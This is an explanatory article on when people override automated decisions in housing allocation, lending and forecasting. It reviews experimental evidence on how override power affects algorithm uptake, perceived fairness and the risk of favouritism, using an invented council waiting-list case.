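# Human overrides of automated decisions: acceptance and the risk of favouritism

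## What does it mean for a person to override an automated decision?

A person overrides an automated decision when they replace or change its result in one case. An automated decision is a result that a rule, a score, a lottery or a statistical model produces about a case. Some results take effect at once, while others go to a person as a recommendation, as when a bank's software suggests that a loan officer refuse an application. Public bodies and firms use automated decisions to allocate school places, loans, social housing and donated organs, and many of them allow overrides.

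People override automated decisions because a formula always leaves something out. In 2009 a judge in the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, considered a council with far more applicants than homes and concluded that no allocation system could avoid hard cases. In the same opinion, available on BAILII, a free archive of British and Irish judgments, the judge said that selection by waiting time offered certainty and "the absence of any subjective evaluation". An override resolves a hard case by reintroducing subjective evaluation.

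The power to override can make people more willing to use an automated system and to accept its decisions. Whoever holds that power can also use it to favour someone.

Acceptance here can mean acceptance by users or by decision subjects. Users are the caseworkers, doctors or loan officers who work with the system. Researchers often measure their acceptance by uptake, the share of cases in which people who could use an algorithm choose to use it. Decision subjects are the people about whom the system decides, and they accept a decision when they regard it as fair and comply with it. One group may accept a system that the other does not. For example, a caseworker may like a system better because she can move names up the list, while an applicant who drops from first place to second as a result may think worse of it for that reason.

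### One list, four points of intervention

Suppose a city has too few flats and ranks applicants by a formula. It gives 5 points for every year of waiting, 30 for an overcrowded home and 40 for a serious illness that the home makes worse. (The case is invented, but *local authority allocation schemes*, a guide by the English housing charity Shelter, describes points and priority bands as the main ways councils rank people.) Vera has waited six years in an overcrowded home, so she has 60 points. Daniel has waited nine years and has such an illness, so he has 85 and is first in line for the next flat. A caseworker may move an applicant up if she finds a serious need that the formula leaves out.

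There are four points at which she, or somebody above her, could put Vera ahead of Daniel.

A caseworker can change a decision through the data they enter. Suppose the caseworker ticks the illness box on Vera's form. Vera now has 100 points and comes first. The formula has worked correctly on the data it was given, so anyone looking for overrides will find none. Entering data often involves a good deal of judgement. Local Government Lawyer reports a case in which the London borough of Islington weighed a psychologist's report and decided not to award 40 "welfare points". Applicants there ordinarily needed 120 points for an offer, so that one assessment was worth a third of the threshold.

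The caseworker decides whether to send Vera's file to someone with wider powers. Osbornes Law's *Case Reiterates Local Authorities should follow Allocation Scheme* explains that the London borough of Hounslow had a panel that considered whether to use the council's discretion for households with several complex needs. The council said it had not referred one family's case to the panel because it could offer "alternative solutions", according to the judgment in The National Archives' *Ulyana Kukhtyak, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Hounslow*. A person who controls referrals can prevent an exception without having the power to grant one.

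The caseworker overrides the result by moving Vera from second place to first without changing the points. This is an override in the plain sense of the word.

The city **changes the rule**, raising the points for overcrowding from 30 to 60. Vera now has 90 points and passes Daniel, as does everyone else in an overcrowded home who was close behind him. Councils routinely make such changes. A proposal reproduced in Open Council Network's *Minor amendment to Housing Allocation Scheme* would raise one instalment of points for households facing eviction from 20 to 35. A rule change isn't an override, because it applies to everybody in the same position, but an official who is looking at Vera's file can pick the change that helps her.

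All four occur together in real systems. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) studied consumer lending in Germany through a roundtable and 13 interviews with 19 experts. The bank's system shows staff a traffic light: green for approve, red for reject, and yellow for no clear recommendation. Front-desk advisers help applicants enter their data. A yellow light sends the case to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system. Staff can depart from a recommendation, or bypass the system and process an application by hand. Management decides the rules the software applies. The interviews show how the process works, but not how often anyone intervenes.

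Favouritism means changing a result to benefit a particular person or group for a reason the rules do not allow. Manipulation is broader and covers any deliberate misuse of one of the four points to steer a decision. The override rate is the number of cases a person overrode divided by the number she could have overridden. It can miss both favouritism and manipulation because neither requires an override, so a caseworker who does all her favours through the illness box can have a rate of zero.

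### Who holds the power

The operator handles the case from day to day. In the city, this is the caseworker, who may have sat in Vera's kitchen and seen the damp. She is the most likely to have private information, meaning relevant facts that a human knows and the system lacks. She is probably also the easiest person for Vera's family to ask for a favour.

A senior official who grants exceptions usually works further from the case. Under Rochford District Council's *Exercising Discretion when making an Allocation Decision*, the case officer writes a report with the facts and the reasons for an exception, and one of two named senior postholders decides. That person must record the reasons for granting or refusing it. The exception may concern only the applicant's priority band, the number of bedrooms, nominations or local connection. Discretion is the range of results a person may choose among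 without breaking the rules, and Rochford keeps that range quite narrow. Islington left its housing director a broader power over special cases with exceptional needs.

Some organisations require an operator and a superior to agree on an override. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-maltreatment hotline where staff could set aside a risk score's recommendation, but some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

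A reviewer acts only when an applicant appeals, so applicants rather than officials select the cases. This makes it hard to compare reviewers' override rates with caseworkers'. Suppose a caseworker could have changed any of 400 rankings and changed 12, a rate of 3%, while a reviewer heard 20 appeals and changed 8, a rate of 40%. Because the reviewer sees only people who think something went wrong, her higher rate doesn't mean she is thirteen times as willing to interfere.

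One person can fill several of these posts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, defines roles rather than individuals, so a radiologist may use a diagnostic system, correct a single output and report a pattern of errors to the people who supervise the system as a whole. In a small housing office, the official who refused Vera's exception might also hear her appeal, and the appeal would then be worth little.

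### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the literature calls the person with this power a "human in the loop". In its broad sense, the phrase covers any arrangement in which a person takes part in a decision, or can step in, before it takes effect. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use such a broad definition, which includes even someone who merely rubber-stamps the output. They also call their definition misleading, because it directs attention to the person involved in the individual decision and away from everyone who chose the data, designed the system or framed the question. In the city, the caseworker is in the loop but the committee that gave overcrowding 30 points is not, although its choice affects every applicant on the list.

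In a narrower usage, a human in the loop approves each decision, while a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor from discussions of deployed decision systems. A control loop takes readings from a machine and sends instructions back to it, but a decision about a flat has no such return path. The phrase "human in the loop" is also vague, which lets organisations imply safety without explaining what the human does.

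Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but define them by the person's causal role rather than her position. Their test is whether the process can deliver an effective decision without her. If it can't, her part is constitutive and she is in the loop; they compare her to a gate. If the process reaches a decision by default but she can prevent or change the outcome, her part is corrective and she is on the loop, like a switch. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) has taken up the distinction.

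In the city's case, the caseworker is a gate if no offer letter goes out until she signs it, and a switch if letters go out every Friday unless she stops one. Older scales of automation put "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes" on neighbouring steps, as though the second were only slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind, which seems right for favouritism. As a gate, the caseworker can harm Daniel by leaving his letter unsigned, and her signature is on every offer, honest or not. As a switch, she has to act to change the ranking, because it stands if she does nothing.

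Neither position guarantees that the person thinks about the decision. A caseworker who signs 200 letters without reading them is still a gate. She may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should prevail. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 article by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes it as over-reliance on AI outputs. This bias harms people whose cases needed an override but didn't get one.

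Baum and Laux also sort corrections by their timing. Someone who steps in before a decision takes effect can change that decision. Someone who audits the logs every week can change only later ones, and someone who sets limits in advance shapes the whole range of possible decisions, much as the city does when it rewrites its points. An appeal that Vera brings after Daniel has moved in is harder to classify. The reviewer corrects the original ranking too late to be in its loop, but she is a gate in the appeal because it can't be decided without her. Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, so when an organisation says it has a human in the loop, it's worth asking where it draws that boundary.

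### Four overrides that look alike

The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The questions for checking compliance in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) include how a system logs such acts. Suppose the city keeps a log, and one line reads: "Vera, moved from second to first, exceptional need." At least four different things could have happened.

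The caseworker may have made a justified exception. Vera's father leaves hospital next week in a wheelchair, he has nowhere else to go, and the form has no field for this. Züger and colleagues heard of a similar real case. A man near retirement had accepted a severance payment that would comfortably support him and his partner for the ten months until his pension began. The bank's rating system registered no current income and would have produced a refusal, but staff could overrule it.

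Or she made an honest mistake. Perhaps she misread a doctor's letter, or didn't realise that the formula had already given Vera 30 points for overcrowding. She meant to apply the rules, and would reverse the change if somebody showed her the error.

Unconscious bias is harder to see, even for the person who has it. The caseworker may find applicants more believable if they talk like her, and so see exceptional needs among them more often. She sincerely believes each reason she writes down. One expert told Züger and colleagues about a lender that will turn down a sound application if the employee has a bad gut feeling about it. That feeling might come from ten years of experience or from the applicant's accent, and the employee may not know which.

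Finally, Vera may be the caseworker's cousin, or may have paid her. This is deliberate favouritism. The caseworker knows that the rules do not allow her real reason, and she writes "exceptional need" because an honest colleague would write the same.

The four differ in whether the rules allow the reason that actually moved the caseworker and, if they don't, whether she knows that. The log line contains neither fact. Checking the file will expose a misread letter or an invented illness, but it can miss favouritism. Suppose Vera is the cousin *and* her father really is coming home in a wheelchair. Every document is genuine and the recorded reason is a good one, but the caseworker would not have helped a stranger whose father was in the same condition. Any evidence of that would be in the strangers' files.

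## Does the power to override make people more willing to use an algorithm?

In most experiments, people chose an algorithm more often when they could change its results. The increase ranged from 7 percentage points to more than 40, and much of that variation seems to come from differences in what people would have used instead. Most participants were students or people doing paid tasks online. There is much less evidence about people like the city's caseworker, who would use a system every day at work.

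Researchers studied this question because people often reject algorithms that forecast better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31% of whom used algorithms when making clinical predictions. The same three researchers had found in 2015 that most people would rely on an algorithm if they knew nothing about its record. After seeing it make mistakes, people were much more likely to prefer a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human. The researchers called this reluctance algorithm aversion. Almost any useful forecasting algorithm is sometimes wrong, so a person who can't tolerate mistakes will end up rejecting nearly every algorithm whose forecasts she follows for long enough.

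### Forecasting test scores

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people would put up with a flawed model if they could correct it. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentiles that 20 real American high-school students had reached on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of those who took the test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They could get help from a statistical model that used the same facts and drew on the records of thousands of students. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

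Participants earned a $5 bonus if their forecasts were off by no more than 5 percentiles on average. The bonus fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error, and anyone off by more than 25 percentiles earned no bonus.

One group had to choose between using their own 20 forecasts and using the model's unchanged, and only 32% chose the model. In another group, people who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third group, they could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it. The remaining participants received the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. Because they had no choice to make, the study doesn't show how many people would choose a model if they could change its forecasts without limit, as many real systems allow.

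All three groups that could adjust the model's forecasts to some degree made smaller errors and earned more than the group that had to use the model unchanged or not at all. They did better because they relied more on the model, not because they were better forecasters. People who refused the model were much more likely to make very large errors.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because an adjustable model is at least as good for the person choosing it as a fixed one. She can always leave it alone, and if she believes she can improve on it, she has a good reason to prefer it. The more important question is how small the permitted change can become before people stop caring about it.

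Dietvorst and colleagues tested this with 816 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. When participants couldn't adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. That rose to 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2. The three limits didn't differ significantly. Two percentiles is very little when the model is typically off by 17.5. The bonus moved in steps of 10 cents for every 5 percentiles of average error, so two-percentile changes could raise it by 10 cents at most. People who chose the model under the two-percentile limit moved its forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

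In both studies people chose before trying the model, but aversion comes from experience with an algorithm's mistakes. A third study, with 818 people, therefore had two rounds. In the first, the researchers assigned each participant to accept the model's forecasts, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or change them freely. Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and those limited to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit. In the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model with no changes, compared with 12% of those who had had to accept them. Dietvorst and colleagues point out a weakness in this comparison, which is that people who had to accept the model's forecasts made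 none of their own, so they never learned how badly they would have done.

### Choosing between a model and another person

In these studies, participants chose between the model and their own judgement, which people tend to think well of. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, avoided this by using the same test-score task but having participants choose between the model's forecasts and another person's. The 292 participants were mostly students in Zurich. The researchers picked human forecasts that differed from the model's by at most 2 percentiles, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs, depending on the accuracy of one forecast drawn at random.

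The 108 participants who had to submit the forecast they received unchanged chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The other 184, who could adjust the forecast as much as they liked, chose the algorithm 73% of the time.

Sele and Chugunova report a p-value of 0.01 for that difference, so a gap this large would turn up in about one in a hundred such experiments if adjustment had no effect. But each person chose four times, once before every block of five students. Somebody who picks the algorithm once will probably pick it again, so the 1,168 choices carry less information than choices from 1,168 separate people would. Sele and Chugunova do not state in their main text whether the test allows for this. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.01 if every choice is independent and about 0.2 if each person in effect chose only once, and the right figure lies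 somewhere between. People who picked the algorithm every time account for most of the difference, which suggests that the choices were far from independent. A regression that controlled for participants' characteristics did give a result in the same direction. The gain is probably real, but 7 points is an uncertain estimate of its size.

The groups also differed in another way, because people who could adjust knew that 40% of the time they would get the source they hadn't chosen. This let the researchers test whether people handle a preferred adviser better, and they found no good evidence of that. People have less reason to think carefully about a choice that counts only 60% of the time, which seems more likely to obscure a preference than to create one.

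Letting people adjust the recommendations made the forecasts slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when people couldn't change the recommendation and 18.0 when they could (p = 0.04). Participants changed 63% of the recommendations they were free to change, but they changed the least accurate ones less often. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which missed the student's true result by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. Their changes were also smaller in the worst quarter, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3.

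Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". They did fail, but they had little chance of knowing when to intervene, because they saw only the nine facts that the model used, and the model was badly wrong about students whose scores didn't fit their profiles. The caseworker who has seen the damp in Vera's kitchen is better placed to know, but whether professionals with such private information improve decisions is a separate question.

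The 66% figure also casts doubt on how common algorithm aversion is, because these participants preferred the algorithm even when they couldn't change anything. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had already argued that the idea of widespread distrust is hard to reconcile with how readily people use Google Search or take suggestions from Netflix. Sele and Chugunova report that in one of that paper's experiments, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's.

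Where most people already accept the algorithm, the power to override it can't increase acceptance by as much, but this explains only some of the gap between the studies. Allowing adjustment reduced the share of choices that went against the algorithm by about a fifth in Zurich, about two fifths on Mechanical Turk, and more than three fifths in the first laboratory study.

### Repeating the test

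*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered study that repeated the core of the Dietvorst experiment with a new task. Its 280 participants forecast hourly bicycle hires from the weather, the time and the type of day. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 51.1% of participants chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles (p = 0.003).

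| Experiment | Alternative to the model | Chose the model when it was fixed | Chose the model when it was adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | Own forecasts | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | Own forecasts | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Own forecasts | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's forecasts | 66% | 73% |

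The limit of 50 bicycles still allowed substantial adjustments. Demand averaged 190 bicycles an hour and the model's average error was about 80, so an adjustment of 50 could correct more than half of a typical error. The experiment is good evidence that letting people adjust forecasts makes them more willing to use an algorithm, but it provides little evidence about whether a token adjustment would be enough.

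Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had less success when they reran the original test on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a similar website. They confirmed the earlier finding only in part and reported problems in reproducing it.

They also compared two kinds of control. Outcome control means having a say in how the model's predictions are used in the decision, such as the power to override them. Process control means having a say in how the model is built. Letting people choose the training algorithm, the method by which the model learns from data, made them more willing to use the resulting model, but letting them choose which facts went into it did not. People who had both kinds of control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one.

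*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews older research, which also suggests that users who have a say in choosing a model and its settings can be more satisfied and less inclined to adjust its forecasts later. This is relevant to a housing office concerned about favouritism, because a caseworker who helps choose the city's formula affects every applicant's ranking, which makes it a poor way to favour one applicant when a flat becomes free.

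### Workers who could ignore the advice

Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran his experiment with people doing their ordinary jobs at a company with drinks vending machines in and around Tokyo. Their work included choosing the products for each machine. His algorithm recommended a selection for every machine each week and used that week's sales to update the next recommendation.

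The algorithm raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers didn't follow it, according to HKUST (2023), Kawaguchi's university in Hong Kong. The company paid the workers to increase sales, so they had a reason to take good advice. Their uptake was low even though they could ignore the advice whenever they liked, which amounts to an unlimited power to override. An earlier summary from HKUST (2022) reports that the workers gave the extra work as their main reason. There is almost no extra work in a laboratory, where participants can accept the model with one click. High-performing workers were the most likely to ignore the algorithm, and workers who did adopt it tended to avoid using it on the busiest machines.

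Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and fed their predictions into the algorithm as its starting values. Some workers now followed it, and high performers were more likely to do so than others, but the effect was small.

Cheng and Chouldechova found that a say over inputs didn't help, perhaps because their participants chose which kinds of facts a model should use for a task that was new to them. The vending-machine workers instead supplied their own forecasts about products and customers they knew, and a worker might reasonably trust the advice more once it took account of what she knew.

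None of these algorithms was a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment with chatbots. Participants judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, and learned that the answers came either from human economists or from AI chatbots. They did not systematically favour the economists, so there may be less aversion to overcome with chatbots. But participants couldn't change the answers, so the experiment didn't test the effect of an override. That effect may seldom matter in everyday use, because somebody who asks a chatbot to draft a letter can edit the draft. She rarely faces the all-or-nothing choice that put people off in the Dietvorst experiments, though she would if her employer sent the drafts out automatically.

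### Why adjustment helps

Dietvorst and colleagues think people want some control over the outcome but don't much mind how little they get. Their best evidence is that people were about as willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts by at most 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10.

People might instead want to be able to step in when the algorithm is obviously wrong, even if they accept that it will usually be right. If that were the main reason, a larger allowance should have attracted more people, because a 2-percentile change can't repair a 20-percentile mistake, but it didn't. In the first study, too, people who could replace half of the forecasts with any number they liked chose the model about as often as people who could only adjust each one slightly. Sele and Chugunova gave no feedback on accuracy during their experiment, so nobody saw the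 algorithm make a particular mistake, yet the option to adjust still seems to have raised uptake. Participants in all these studies did know the average error, so a general worry about mistakes may still have played a part.

Bohlen and colleagues tested whether understanding the model would make people more willing to use it. They showed half of their participants charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the forecast. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues note that participants may not have studied the charts, and that detecting an effect this small would take well over a thousand people. Still, in the same experiment, the power to adjust the forecast made a difference of almost 23 percentage points.

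People seem to want control over forecasts whether they come from a machine or a person. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant with no special expertise. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake of the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and of the person's from 21% to 41%. People may dislike committing themselves to any source they know to be fallible, and being able to override it makes the commitment less complete.

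The shared-credit explanation is harder to test. A worker who has adjusted a forecast can think of it as partly her own and tell her manager that she contributed. The high performers in Tokyo fit this explanation, since they became more willing to use the algorithm once it included their own predictions, but they may just have thought it was better informed. In the third Dietvorst study, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts later chose the unadjusted model more often, which would be odd if they wanted a share of the credit.

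Laboratory participants, however, have no manager to impress and no career to protect. Almog (2026) argues that AI use at work is often visible or trackable, and that workers care how others see them. An override in an office might therefore show effort, or protect the worker from blame when something goes wrong. The forecasting experiments can't measure how much either effect would matter.

### How little discretion is enough

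In the Mechanical Turk study, letting people move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles raised uptake by 24 points, and a limit of 2 percentiles raised it by 21. People were therefore almost as willing to use the algorithm with a fifth of the discretion. Each group had only roughly 200 people, so the true difference between the limits could be somewhat larger, and the study tested no limits below 2 percentiles or above 10.

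People were also more accurate when their adjustments were limited than when they could adjust freely. In the second round of the third study, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust it freely and 18.2 for those who left it alone. These groups may have differed to begin with, because people picked their own methods. But the researchers randomly assigned which kind of adjustment each person could choose, and those offered the limited kind did better overall than those offered the free kind.

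A little discretion may therefore be enough to achieve much of the gain in uptake. It's less clear what "a little" means outside forecasting. Two percentiles barely alter a forecast, but on a waiting list a few points can decide who gets a home. Suppose the city lets its caseworker add up to 5 points to any application. A favour couldn't move Vera, who has 60 points, ahead of Daniel, who has 85, but it could lift her past everyone with 61 to 64. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not improve forecasts when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Similarly, the cap would keep Vera behind Daniel even if her father really were coming home in a wheelchair.

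## Do people accept a decision more readily when a human can change it?

People usually rate a decision as fairer when a human can change it. The gain is small in most experiments, and it depends on what people expect the human to do with that power.

The caseworker in the invented city knows whether she means to use her override honestly, but Daniel, who is first in line for the next flat, has to guess. The override means that somebody might notice a need the formula missed, but they might also put a cousin ahead of him.

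Surveys from before 2022 suggest that many people want a human to check or make decisions. In a representative German survey, 73% of respondents did not want algorithms to make decisions without a human check. About 64% of respondents in a European survey said they would rather have humans decide, even though algorithms might be objective. The other option was to say that algorithms make more objective decisions that are the same for everyone.

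### Paying for discretion

In early 2020, researchers in a university laboratory tested whether people would pay for a human decision-maker, and what they would be paying for. Participants called workers spent eight minutes dragging computer sliders to the midpoint, earning 10 cents for each one. The computer then picked one worker in each pair at random, doubled that worker's earnings and pooled the two amounts. People disagree about how to split such a pool, because one worker may have done more and the other may have been luckier.

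Other participants, the deciders, had each picked one of six rules for the split, including equal shares, reward by merit, winner-takes-all and mixtures of these. A lottery then selected one of their picks, and the workers did not learn which until the end. Before starting work, the workers could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply the rule.

In the first study, 60 workers could choose a computer that would apply the rule automatically or a human who could switch to another rule after seeing what each worker had earned. 55% paid for the human, 18% paid for the computer, and 27% kept their 10 cents. In the second study, 58 workers could choose the same computer or a human who would lose an entire €10 payment for switching rules. Only 14% paid for this human, while 19% paid for the computer and 67% kept their money.

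So the workers valued the human's freedom to depart from the rule, and few would pay just to have a person apply it. The samples were small, and the students came from a technical university, where people may be more at ease with computers than most. We would also expect the second result if a human who can't afford to change the rule is in practice no different from a computer.

Only four of the 20 deciders who could switch without cost did so, and all four returned to the rule they had picked before they knew anything about the pair they were deciding on. In the second study, one of the 15 deciders gave up €10 to do the same. In these cases, workers who had paid because they wanted someone to look at their particular case got the decider's general opinion about fairness instead.

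Workers who ended up with the free human positioned about 19 sliders correctly, compared with 28 for those who ended up with the computer (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that weaker workers hoped a human would take pity on them, but they can't tell whether these workers were less able or just tried less hard.

Participants sat in closed cubicles, identified only by code numbers, and the deciders saw only earnings and luck, so nobody could easily help a friend. The experiment therefore measured how much people like discretion when favouritism is nearly impossible, a condition that housing offices rarely meet.

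### How much the human has to do

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested whether the public cares if a person with the power to override an automated decision uses it after studying every case or almost never uses it. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and described three kinds of public decision to each of them: police predicting which areas of a city face a risk of violent crime, a school selecting applicants by their chance of graduating, and an immigration officer placing refugees where they are likely to find work.

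The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the procedure, with about 400 people in each. In one, a human analyses the case and decides alone. In another, an algorithm assesses the case, but a human always does her own analysis before deciding. In a third, the human usually relies on the algorithm and sometimes does her own analysis, but still makes the final decision. In the last, the algorithm decides and no human can override it. Participants rated each procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) without learning any outcomes.

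| Decision | Human alone | Algorithm, and a human analyses every case | Algorithm, and a human analyses some cases | Algorithm alone, no override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

The last two columns come closest to showing the effect of the override alone. In both, the algorithm settles most cases, but in one a human analyses occasional cases and can change the result. Together, those two differences raised the average rating by 0.20 points. Having the human analyse every case raised it by another 0.36. Users of an algorithm in the forecasting experiments were content with a token power to adjust it, but the public seems to care more about whether the person with that power analyses the cases.

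All these effects are small. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report them as *r*, a measure on which 0.1 conventionally counts as small. The *r* is 0.155 for the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated procedures, and 0.044 for the gap between the last two columns. Even the algorithm that nobody could override scored above the midpoint of the scale.

Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be. They expected the most accurate results when a human and an algorithm both analysed every case, and this belief explains a considerable part of that procedure's advantage over a human working alone. It doesn't explain why they rated the algorithm without an override as less fair than a human, because they expected the two to be about equally accurate (4.83 for the algorithm and 4.90 for the human, a difference that could easily be chance). So even if a city publishes excellent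 accuracy figures for its housing formula, applicants may still object to having no human involved.

Policing was the exception, in that a human officer working alone did no better than the algorithm that nobody could override. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think this may reflect a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They didn't measure trust, and the three scenarios differ in other ways (for example, a board rather than one person decides on school admissions). But the pattern is consistent with people valuing human judgement only when they trust the human. Participants still gave 5.02 to an officer who worked with an algorithm on every case, perhaps because they thought each would check the other.

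Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser with a similar result. After seeing a picture suggesting that the local police department employed too few Black officers, Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer for traffic control.

### When people expect favouritism

The descriptions Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used did not mention that the human might favour someone. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) raised that possibility directly in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*.

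In the first study, 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced manager would decide, and at the other an AI program would. Participants rated which would be more impartial, on a scale from –10 (the human) to +10 (the AI). The average was +4.2, a large effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.81). Yet 77% wanted the manager to decide.

Many people apparently don't want an impartial decision about themselves, which would explain what looks like a contradiction. Participants thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job, and one complained that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm". Some of the support for human decision-makers comes from people who hope to influence them.

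In the second study, 369 people considered four situations: applying for a job, a loan or a university place, and trying to keep a job during layoffs. In each, they could have the decision made by a program that ignored race, gender, age and social class, or by a human known to have preferences about such things. Claudy and colleagues varied whom those preferences helped. People chose the human 63% of the time when the bias favoured them and 19% of the time when it went against them. In a third group, people knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, and they chose the program 63% of the time.

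That third group is in much the same position as most people on a waiting list. Daniel may have heard that housing office staff favour their friends, but not know who those friends are. If Vera is the caseworker's cousin, she belongs with the people who chose a human biased in their favour, and her enthusiasm for the override is not evidence that it is fair.

Claudy and colleagues asked people which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to secure the job, loan or place. That wording probably exaggerated the swing, because it invites people to pick whatever helps them most. The researchers also described the program as guaranteed to have no demographic preferences, a guarantee that real programs lack. The answers show how strongly people respond to the direction of a bias, but not what they would think fair for everybody.

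A third study, with 318 people, provided weaker evidence. Participants imagined that they were retail managers applying for a new job and that others in their industry either respected them or looked down on them. In the respected group, 19% chose an AI interviewer over a human one, compared with 41% in the group that was looked down on, so most people in both groups preferred the human. The second group also felt less qualified, which makes it hard to say how much of the difference came from fear of bias. Most people may prefer human judgement unless they are fairly sure it will be biased.

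### Suspicion without any favouritism

The possibility of favouritism may reduce people's acceptance of an institution even when nobody does anything wrong. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, ran an online experiment with 212 people, nearly all students, from a participant pool at the University of Hamburg. Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them up and let them choose who would redistribute the pair's tokens.

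Participants in Hamburg chose between an uninvolved person told to decide fairly and an algorithm based on a survey of what several hundred people thought fair. About 64% of choices went to the algorithm. The slider workers had almost the reverse preference, probably in part because the options were described differently. The slider computer applied an unknown rule chosen by lottery, whereas the Hamburg algorithm reflected the views of several hundred people and the human alternative offered only one stranger's opinion. A preference for a human or an algorithm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each would decide.

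Chugunova and Luhan added a possible source of bias for one group of participants. At the start, all participants had chosen which of two paintings they preferred. Trivial choices like this can make people favour others who chose the same way. The researchers revealed the choices to this group, so each participant in it knew whether the potential human decider shared her taste or her partner's.

Participants chose the algorithm about as often with this information as without it (63.9% and 63.3%). Whether the human was likely to favour them or the other person made no difference. But those who had the information later rated the decisions about a third of a point lower for both fairness and satisfaction, on seven-point scales. The human deciders had not favoured people who shared their taste in paintings.

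This is the most direct evidence that suspicion alone can reduce acceptance, but the estimate combines decisions by humans with decisions by the algorithm, which took no account of paintings. Learning that the group was divided may have put people off the whole exercise, rather than the human in particular.

Chugunova and Luhan also found that participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's, after controlling for how each decision affected participants' earnings. This advantage isn't very secure, because it is smaller and not statistically significant in some of the article's other calculations. The working-paper version, *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), reported that people found the two equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithm.

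Decisions that followed no consistent principle had a much larger effect, such as ones that treated tokens from luck, effort and talent in ways no single idea of fairness could explain. Participants rated these decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whoever had made them, though they did tolerate principles they disagreed with. An override may provoke the same reaction, because an exception with no visible reason looks inconsistent even if the caseworker had a very good reason for it.

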